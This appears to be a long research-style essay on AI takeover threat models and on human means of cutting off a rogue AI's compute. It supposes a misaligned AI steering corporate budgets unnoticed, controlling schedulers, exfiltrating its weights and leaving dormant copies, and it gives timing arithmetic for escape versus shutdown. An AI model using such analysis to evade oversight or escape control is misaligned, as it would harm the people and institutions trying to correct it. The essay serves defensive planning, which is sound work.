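Technicians, fab engineers and miners already keep an AI's compute running, and companies already pay them, so an AI that left these people alive and at work would not need to salvage motors or solar panels. To gain operational control of their work, it would have to decide what the companies plan, buy and build, and what they tell their staff to do. The companies might give it that power just because it makes these decisions well.

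A company's planners estimate how much compute it will need, and its buyers choose who supplies the chips, power and buildings. Investment decisions commit the money, often years ahead, and supervisors turn the plans into instructions for particular people. Software already does some of the supervising. For example, Google's data-center technicians follow repair plans that start from an AI's diagnosis.

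In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to push companies to hand bigger decisions to AI too. Once AI makes better and faster choices about investments and supply chains, a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Not every company has given in to this pressure yet. In May, the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that even a new record for how long AI can work autonomously would not by itself persuade American companies "to hand over the wheel".

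### From a recommendation to a plan nobody can check

An imaginary cloud company decides every quarter how much to spend on data centers. At first, an AI agent forecasts demand and recommends a budget. The finance staff make their own forecast, and when the two disagree, somebody finds out why. The AI has some influence, but people can still catch its mistakes.

After two years, the AI's forecasts have usually been more accurate than the staff's. The company lets it place small orders itself, for cables and spare power supplies, and raises the spending limit whenever a few months pass without trouble. The scenario *AI 2027* describes the same pattern among consumers, who at first want to confirm every purchase and later let AI agents make small ones automatically. The cloud company's staff still approve the large projects, but they now read the AI's analysis instead of doing their own.

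Then the company stops paying for the second forecast. The analysts who made it leave, and nobody trains new ones for a job that AI is about to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It reinforces itself, because the company needs the AI more as it loses human skill. After that, managers can judge the AI only by its results.

Results are a poor guide to whether the AI's advice was good. Suppose the AI recommends 500 megawatts of new capacity and customers fill it within a month. If demand exceeds supply, they would also have filled 300 megawatts, and perhaps 700, so the result doesn't show that 500 was the right amount. A poor choice of site or supplier would be just as hard to spot, since nobody knows what the alternatives would have earned.

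Banks, chip suppliers and power companies review a project before they sign and might still object, but if their staff rely on the same AI model, their approval adds little assurance. The board can still vote against the plan, but it has no other plan, and the company could lose its place in the queue for chips if it delays. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organization can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. They think independent fallback systems and retained expertise could prevent this. In this example, the company could have retained expertise by keeping its analysts.

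If a misaligned AI in this position could steer just 2 percent of a $70 billion annual budget between options that reviewers considered equally good, it would control $1.4 billion a year. It might prefer sites with their own gas turbines, racks that robots can service, or management software that it can access, and there would be a sound business case for each choice. It would still need to control the scheduler to run its own work on the chips.

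### Anthropic's $895 billion

A budget of $70 billion is realistic. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed commitments to spend $895.4 billion on data centers through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic would earn roughly that much in a year at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The largest commitments are to Broadcom (about $161 billion), Google ($121 billion), SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion).

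Many other companies are helping to pay for this. In one $63 billion deal, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. Companies are already expanding compute on a huge scale without an AI having to seize anything.

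Anthropic has an ordinary commercial reason for the commitments, since customers want more compute than it has. It usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter demand exceeded supply, and it bought $5 billion worth of short-term capacity at much higher prices. The commitments are not evidence that an AI is in control, because the total could be just as large whether people or Claude had made every decision. The decisions themselves would be better evidence. It would be worrying, for instance, if executives could not explain why they had signed a contract, or if orders went ahead after the board had tried to cancel them.

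Strong demand for compute makes a misaligned AI planner harder to detect, because an AI that faithfully served the company and an AI that wanted compute for itself would both recommend buying more. A misaligned AI could give honest advice for years and build up a good record. Its advice would look suspicious only when its interests diverged from the company's, for example if demand fell and it still recommended building.

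Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. Publishing these two figures would reveal much more about AI control of a company than its total spending does.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI ever seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without human work. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of its income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and people have less money to influence what companies produce. Strikes also lose force when an employer can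 use AI instead.

In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable while nearly all economic activity shifts to serving AI, including "building vast computing infrastructure" for purposes that mean nothing to humans. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They compare a government that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. If governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence the law.

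Even if each AI in this story does exactly what its owner asks, the process would help a later misaligned AI, which would find a large and growing supply of compute and few people with the knowledge or authority to object.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that accounts like this one treat society as a passive onlooker because they omit feedback that might stop the problem and include only feedback that worsens it. New technology has often provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to creative-industry unions that have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform global slide less likely.

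This is a fair criticism of the claim that disempowerment would happen everywhere and permanently, but a weaker objection to the claim about incentives. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly discuss unrest, and they expect AI surveillance and AI-run security forces to contain it.

Jedlička also foresees a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people who defend the growth of AI because their livelihoods depend on it. They would include workers at AI companies and infrastructure providers, who would be best placed to stop the machines but also among those with the most to lose by doing so.

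AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* objects instead that writers on AI risk often confuse capability with power. It argues that an AI's power depends on what people connect it to, however capable it is, and that new technology spreads through industries at the pace of human institutions. On this view, the imaginary cloud company lost control because it chose to dismiss its analysts when it could have kept them. That is true, but dismissing them also saved the company money.

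A mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) shows why people might keep too little ability to manage without AI even if they worry about it failing. If an AI generation has a probability p of a serious failure, and M generations of AI come and go within one human generation, the chance of at least one failure in that time is

1 - (1 - p)^M

If each of 20 AI generations has a 5 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 64 percent. People would probably need their independence at some point, so it is worth keeping. If the chance is 0.1 percent per generation, the total is only 2 percent. Keeping the old skills then looks like a waste, and people may retain too few of them to control the AI. The model concerns whole populations, but companies face a similar choice. Amazon made peer review mandatory after the outage involving its agent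 Kiro, and it would have had little reason to do so if the agent had never failed.

### How many people AI still needs

In a debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. That number includes the people who mine the ores, run the power plants and drive the trucks, as well as those who work in data centers and fabs. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group who had been coerced or had willingly sided with the AI could be enough to support a takeover.

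The arithmetic supports her concern. If only one person in a million were willing to work for a misaligned AI, it would have about 8,000 willing workers worldwide. If it needed 20 million, it would have to win over one person in 400, or keep most of its workers from realising whom they were working for.

Lee doubts the number will fall to thousands, even with millions of robots. Some tasks that still need people are scattered across the world, such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre optic cables and crawling through tight spaces to connect them. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't.

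Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million people work at a million sites. If robots took over 99 percent of the work, only 200,000 full-time jobs would remain. But if every site needed one person present, the AI would still need a million people, or several million to cover every shift.

Lee's objection is strong for an AI that wants to sustain a whole modern economy, but weaker for one that only wants to keep its compute running for some years. Such an AI could stockpile materials, abandon the least useful sites or send one repair crew around several mines. Not every site needs a specialist, either. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a possible stage before robots take over, in which a superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Lee also thinks a society in which people follow an AI's instructions could become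 possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of people.

### When AI could do without them

In January, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself if everyone died, might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

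Lee's forecast draws on years of writing about robots that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

Much of this depends on how fast robot production grows. Suppose factories reached the 500,000 humanoids a year that Epoch AI thinks the current supply of parts would allow, and none of the robots wore out. If output then doubled every year, there would be 100 million humanoids after about 8 years. If it doubled every three years, as Epoch AI finds for robots in general, reaching that number would take about 18 years. The first figure is consistent with Cotra's forecast and the second with Lee's, but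 neither includes the time needed to develop a good enough robot.

Cotra also thinks AIs might skip humanoids. A superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a route like this, but thinks it could take decades.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later replaced the single milestone with three that apply to any industry. Each asks what would happen to output if the people could no longer work:

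| Milestone | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output collapses, but machines still produce something |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AIs were removed |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because the people were slowing it down |

No major industry has reached even adequacy. Farming, for example, would stop if farmers stopped work. Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, fabs, fab equipment makers and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within about two years, parity roughly two years later and supremacy within another year. She expects production to follow, because the resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data. After that, she expects progress in production to depend mainly on deploying AI widely and building enough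 robots and other machines for it to control.

AI research may be moving faster than Cotra expected. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a METR investigation found Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI is doing AI research. Cotra responded that a threshold Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed. But the finding concerns people and AI working together, so it doesn't show that AI research could continue without people, and it offers little evidence about mines or fabs.

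Production adequacy is close to self-sufficiency, and Cotra describes production supremacy as far beyond it. At that stage, every country would depend on automated armed forces, and AIs could easily take over the world if they wanted to. But none of the milestones measures who makes the decisions. An AI could control a company's purchasing and investment long before production reached adequacy, while people still did all the physical work.

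### Would workers refuse?

Until AI can run production adequately without people, people could in principle stop it by refusing to work. dnhkng uses this point to argue that an AI could not force experts to share what they know. Even complete surveillance would not reveal why an engineer senses that something is wrong with a batch of wafers. TSMC's American engineers needed 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan, even with colleagues who wanted to teach them.

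This is a good argument against taking the fabs by force, but it doesn't apply to an AI that works through the engineers' employer and pays them to cooperate. Each engineer would see only ordinary orders from an ordinary company. To refuse because of the AI, they would have to suspect it was misaligned, and the evidence might be in investment plans they never see. Most strikes are about pay and conditions, and an AI that controlled the budget could afford to settle them.

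Workers are also likely to disagree about an AI boss. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) studied workers' views of AI agents that stand in for managers, and the workers expected employers to filter out anyone who refused to accept the agents. One thought refusal would succeed only "in industries where talent is scarce". Another was willing to support almost anything that weakened managers' power over staff. An AI that treated people better than their old managers did might therefore win their loyalty with little deception.

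Scarce skills give some workers, such as ASML's engineers, power. dnhkng expects AI to automate about 70 percent of service work but only 30 percent of physical work by 2035, so technicians could keep their bargaining power longer than analysts. But many analysts would then need jobs, and an AI that was good at coaching beginners could train them to replace striking technicians.

Data centers need few workers. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of projects in Texas and New York, it expected them to create 2,400 construction jobs but only about 800 permanent ones, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). That is one permanent job for every $62.5 million. A small staff gives each worker more power to disrupt the work, but it also leaves an employer with fewer people to win over or replace. Even if they all walked out, a well-built site might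 keep running for weeks or months.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that AI's dependence on people gives them only temporary leverage. Its model assumes that a more capable AI is also more independent, so it loses less from conflict, while people lose more. People should therefore make any agreement they want from AI binding while they can still stop the transition, because a later bargain would be on the AI's terms. The assumption may not hold at every stage. AI has advanced much faster at writing code than at servicing fabs, so its capability can grow for years while it depends on technicians almost as much as before. This gives people more time, which helps only if they track how much of the labor, chips and power still depends on them.

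## How humans could cut off an AI's compute

If workers refuse to service an AI's hardware, the AI will stop slowly, if at all. People can deny it compute faster by canceling its accounts, switching off its chips, disconnecting its networks or power, or blocking the supply of new hardware. How well these methods work depends mostly on how far the AI has spread by the time someone acts.

### Who could switch off what

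The times in this table are rough and start when someone with authority gives the order. They apply only if the AI has not disabled the controls.

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What it reaches | What else it harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts | AI developer or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Jobs and tools that use those accounts | Other programs on the same accounts |
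| Shutting down a cluster | Data-center operator | Minutes | Every job on those chips | Other customers' work |
| Shutting down a site | Operator, or technicians in the building | Minutes to an hour | Every chip in the building | All the services it hosts |
| Shutting down a region | Cloud companies, perhaps on a government's orders | Hours to days | Many sites at once | Banks, hospitals and shops that rely on the cloud |
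| Cutting networks | Site operators and telecoms companies | Minutes for a site, days for a country | Copying and communication, but not chips that are already running | Payments, deliveries and emergency calls |
| Cutting power | Site staff or grid operators | Seconds on site, up to days through the grid | Every chip without another source of power | Through the grid: heating, water and medical equipment |
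| Stopping new chips and spare parts | Governments, chipmakers and their suppliers | Months to years | Growth and repair, but not working chips | Everyone else who buys chips |

Revoking an account is quick and disrupts little else, but it doesn't stop copies of the AI running under other accounts. Shutting down a whole region would stop more copies, including undiscovered ones, but it would also stop many unrelated services.

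Cutting power through the grid is a poor way to stop a data center, because it can run on its own generators for days or longer while nearby homes lose power at once. An electrician who opens the data center's breakers by hand stops the servers immediately without cutting power to the town. A government would therefore need to cut a region's power only if it did not know which building to enter or could not get in.

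Disconnecting a site's network leaves the AI running on the chips inside, but stops it from copying itself elsewhere or using outside tools. It is also easy to undo, so it is a sensible first step when staff suspect a problem but can't yet prove it, unless the AI can do serious harm with the equipment in the building.

Stopping the supply of hardware would take longer to work, because chips fail slowly and fabs can run for a while without ASML's parts and service. It would mainly hinder an AI that planned to expand over many years.

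### Acting before the AI moves out of reach

Suppose an AI starts trying to copy itself out of the data center where it runs. A shutdown succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + execution time < escape time

Escape time is how long the AI needs, from its first move, to reach the point where the method people plan to use to cut off its compute would no longer work.

Giving operators standing permission to disconnect a data center can determine whether they stop a model from being copied out. A model with 2 trillion parameters that fills 2 terabytes of storage would take about 4.4 hours to copy over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. If monitoring software flags the unusual traffic after one hour, and managers then argue for six hours before someone spends ten minutes disconnecting the site, they would be almost three hours too late. If the operator on shift has standing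 permission and takes ten minutes to decide, the same ten-minute disconnection would be finished an hour and 20 minutes after the copying began.

The company could also lengthen the escape time by capping outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take 18.5 days, and even the slow managers would stop it. The cap would still let through roughly 300,000 word fragments a second, though some services would need more. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar limit for another purpose. They would restrict the connections between groups of chips so that each group could answer queries but could not easily join the others in training a model. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the chips. A cap offers less protection if a much smaller model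 would serve the AI's purpose.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls the period when a shutdown is still easy the "self-exfiltration window." During this window, a capable AI has just begun to operate independently, but it has no backup infrastructure and still relies on computers that people can identify.

Some ways of cutting off an AI's compute stop working sooner than others. If an AI has copied itself to a second building in the same city, shutting down the first site will not stop it, but a regional shutdown would still reach both copies. A broader shutdown therefore stays effective for longer, but it also takes longer to arrange because more people have to agree to it.

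Sienicki and Sienicki describe the human response as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and point out that people can sometimes skip the understanding. An automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone knows what caused it. The drawback is false alarms. If a company has 200 sites and the trigger at each one fires wrongly on one day in a thousand, it will have a false alarm every five days on average. The company might accept that if the trigger only blocked large outgoing transfers for an hour, but not if it switched off the building.

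An AI that has spread widely is much harder to remove completely. If it has copies at 100 sites and each shutdown has an independent 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all 100 succeed is 37 percent. The attempt would still be worthwhile, because on average the AI would lose 99 percent of its sites. But people might not know whether any copies remained, so they would have to keep searching.

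Cutting off an AI's compute could also fail even if the AI never spread to other computers. It might finish what it set out to do before anyone noticed, and then switching it off would change little. Or it might become so useful over several years that its owners depended on it too much to stop it.

### Matching the response to the danger

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May, is a plan for responding to an AI that is already operating outside human control. It begins with five "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, robots, production and power. He argues that an AI needs all five to function on a global scale, though some may be enough for it to survive in one area. He lists them roughly in order of how much damage shutting them down would do. Robots are a useful addition to the levers above because they could replace human technicians.

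Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how severe the incident is, and distinguishes an AI that deliberately resists control from an accident in which nothing is resisting:

| Class | Scale of the response | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating systems, using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, human checkpoints |
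| 1 | Serious limits on infrastructure | Cutting or dividing networks, denying compute | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

An accident might involve many AI agents that react to one another too fast for people to follow, as trading programs sometimes do in a market crash. Disconnecting the agents from one another ends the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for such cases, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge and the systems that rapidly shut down a nuclear reactor. The breakers act automatically, and people can reset them quickly. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the agents by default. Companies and governments could install many of these breakers now with fairly little political difficulty.

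Circuit breakers work less well against an AI that resists, because it will adapt to them. Against such an AI, Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate in deliberate steps and keep each step in place until they verify that the threat is gone. This requires legal powers at the level of national security, which are much harder to set up.

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should not choose a response until the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage from the response. This comparison is more useful if it includes probabilities. If shutting down a region for a day costs $5 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the shutdown is worth doing whenever the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.5 percent, so officials could reasonably act on a suspicion. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 response, however, to disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions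 of people, and he would require extremely high confidence before anyone ordered it. He admits that such confidence may be hard to get quickly, and the AI might have had weeks to prepare by the time officials were sure.

There may also be few useful steps between the mildest response and a much harsher one. Gruetzemacher doubts that many incidents would involve just two or three data centers. An AI that has escaped from one has probably spread to many, so officials could go within hours from switching off a building to considering restrictions on a country's networks.

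Once the AI is contained, Gruetzemacher wants people to neutralize the threat before they lift the restrictions, for example by restarting data centers in a safe mode that allows only diagnosis. If they reconnected everything while copies of the AI remained, they would face the same threat again, and the AI may have learned from the attempt. It might leave dormant copies that become active when services return. Replacing the affected computers and networks would give almost complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he thinks societies would rarely choose it. Each day without networks or power does more harm, so the pressure to reconnect would grow while the checks were under way.

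Preparation could ease this pressure. A country with stocks of food and medicine can leave its networks off for longer. Gruetzemacher also proposes robots with hardware that stops them from working unless people regularly renew their authorization, and power stations with physical shut-offs that hackers can't bypass. Restarting a station would require two people to be present. The main advantage of these measures is that nobody has to outsmart the AI.

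He hopes that they would also deter an AI from trying to seize control, but that is less certain. He notes that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks, because it would gain nothing by waiting.

The framework leaves out how to detect an incident and verify what is happening, and only briefly covers coordination between countries. A response is most likely to fail the timing condition during detection and decision. The framework is therefore more useful as a guide to what people should prepare than as evidence that they would act in time.

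### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three ways the United States could respond if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity. Each could work globally, and the US might be able to carry it out alone at short notice. He excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data center, so his pessimistic findings apply only to last resorts.

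The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. Near its peak, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless, metal-sided building weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the induced voltage to about 50 volts, and many modern devices have some surge protection. Large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings.

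Each explosion also covers a limited area, producing more than 75 percent of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Long wires pick up far more of the pulse than short ones, so the power grid might suffer more than the servers. People would lose electricity and communications when they most needed them. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. Where officials know which data centers to target, they can cut the power instead.

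Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would be very hard to complete. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell data where to go. Nearly all of them would have to act together, and many are outside the United States.
- The operators of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch off its 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the US and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
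- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables.

A partial shutdown is more realistic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. One county in Virginia handled an estimated 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016. Satellites and private cables would still carry some data, so the AI's copies could probably keep in touch, but more slowly. The disruption could help people if they had another way to coordinate. Otherwise, they might lose more than the AI did, since its copies could follow an agreed plan while governments tried to reach their own engineers.

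The remaining option is to release other AI tools against the hostile AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up computing capacity the AI could otherwise use, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete it. Nobody has built either for this purpose. A hunter might need as much freedom as its target to be effective, and people could then lose control of both. The hunter would have more compute, because it could use whole data centers openly while the hostile AI had to rely on scattered machines it could break into. It would lose this advantage if the hostile AI already ran the data centers.

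Vermeer considers the AI tools somewhat more promising than the other options but highly speculative. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one. This strengthens the case for acting inside the self-exfiltration window, when a technician with access to the building can do more to stop the AI than 150 nuclear explosions could later.

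### What would have to be ready

In July 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California listed the technical measures that governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, grade the technology for each one. "High" means there are no technical hurdles, "medium" means that putting the measure into practice would take significant effort, and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists. These are some of their grades:

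| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, restricting what a data center does, verifiably shutting down fabs |
| Medium | Moving AI chips into registered data centers, restricting chipmaking equipment and materials, protecting models from theft |
| Low | Chips that report their location, usage limits built into chips, monitoring of consumer computers |

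Most of the measures that are ready rely on people entering buildings and counting what is inside, while those that would let governments control chips remotely are not ready. A high grade does not mean a measure is politically feasible. Inspecting a data center is technically simple, but a country that regards its AI as a military asset may not let foreign inspectors in.

A set of trusted servers can locate a chip remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Until chips are more secure, inspectors would have to count them in person and install cameras to check that none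 leave.

Barnett and colleagues also propose a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries could verify compliance fairly easily, since fabs are large, expensive and few. They think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if it starts early enough. Under the forecasts they cite, AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so starting the moratorium two years later would leave ten times as much compute in use. If an AI were already out of control, a moratorium would only limit further growth in compute, and better software could partly offset that limit.

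Their list for emergencies is shorter and much less developed. If the AI is confined to data centers, they think shutting it down would be relatively straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down at all. They suggest making it harder for an AI to spread, for example by having cloud companies and online banks check that their customers are real people. Such checks would also slow down an AI that tried to rent compute openly, which is probably easier than stealing it.

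### Finding the AI and deciding what to do

Most of these methods require people to know where the AI is running. On a company's own cluster, the scheduler should show which chips run which jobs. But if the AI controls the scheduler, staff would need another source of information, such as network traffic measured by separate equipment. If the AI is running outside the company, investigators might trace an internet address to a particular machine, but Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking an AI down could be "effectively impossible".

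Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for hidden data centers, because few companies make the chips and developers can increasingly spread one training job over many smaller sites that are hard to spot. With a complete register of chips, officials would know which buildings to check but not which one held the AI, so they might have to shut down a hundred other sites to be sure of shutting down the right one.

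Officials also have to work out who or what is behind an attack. RAND tested this in 2025 in four two-hour exercises, each with a different group playing the president's national security advisers. The 50 participants included 17 current or former government staff or senior officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players first learned that an unknown attacker had killed 26 people in Los Angeles through a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

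The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and mobilize to deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If an AI had launched it, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could make the right response impossible by the second. Officials who have spent years preparing for a human enemy may suspect one first, even if the AI frames no one.

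The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and making plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Because these steps don't require working out who is responsible first, they could save days, which matters for the timing condition.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second round. That result partly reflects the scenario, which assumed the agents were already everywhere. The players' complaints about the first round are better evidence, because they concern what the government can do now. They did not know which systems to unplug, and they thought the government had a poor ability to shut down robots and other connected machines. Smith and colleagues note that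 the government would also depend on AI companies for expertise and on the owners of the affected networks for information.

Someone must also have the authority to order a shutdown. A cloud company can normally stop a job on its own servers without asking anyone, so its staff may be able to act long before a government can. An order covering several companies would need a legal basis, and the companies might challenge it. No single government can order shutdowns everywhere. Gruetzemacher points out that if the AI has spread abroad, officials need other countries' cooperation or have to violate their sovereignty. The players in RAND's exercises ran into the same problem with imported robots, whose manufacturers may be the only ones able to switch them off.

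Even people with clear authority to cut off an AI may hesitate if hospitals, banks or delivery companies rely on it. Their hesitation adds to the decision time, and it grows with the number of services the AI runs. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend tested procedures for switching to an independent alternative. Meta already rehearses sudden power failures in its data centers, and companies could rehearse the loss of an AI in much the same way, to find out before an emergency which services stop and whether the backup depends on the same AI.

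Switching off the AI also does not undo what it has already done. If it has placed orders, changed settings in a fab or persuaded people to act for it, someone has to find and reverse those actions separately.

### Export controls as a precedent

Governments already deny compute to particular actors. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends earlier controls on shipping AI chips by restricting who can use them remotely. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, so they did not need to import them.

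A new US export rule requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a license if they know a data center will use the chips to give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Several linked data centers count as one, so operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, which is an important step toward being able to deny an AI compute.

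Some companies may keep their access, since officials will consider license applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A company that loses its access will probably develop new models more slowly and may fall behind its competitors, but it will still have its existing models, its staff and whatever chips it can use in China.

If governments cut off only a misaligned AI's supply of new compute, it would grow more slowly but keep running. A year's delay could be extremely valuable to people who need time to find the AI or build defences, but it would not be enough to stop it.

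The rule is also far from an emergency measure. Data centers that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That is reasonable for a business but would be useless against an AI that could copy itself in an afternoon. The limit is also generous, since 93 copies of an AI that needed eight chips each could run on fewer than 750. The checks cover only who owns the customer, so an AI that rented compute through an American company would pass them.

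The rule's legal basis is also open to question. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it believed it needed a new law. It has now acted under existing law. If officials can still argue about their powers after months of preparation, they could easily lose a day to the same argument in an emergency.

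Smuggling limits how well any control on chips can work. Scher and Thiergart point out that even physical inspections can't locate all the chips unless governments prevent smuggling. A new US rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the US sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

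Chip smuggling weakens an emergency shutdown, even if the smugglers have nothing to do with AI takeover, because officials don't know where the smuggled chips are. If 1 percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 had gone missing, any register officials used to decide which buildings to switch off would omit 200,000 chips.
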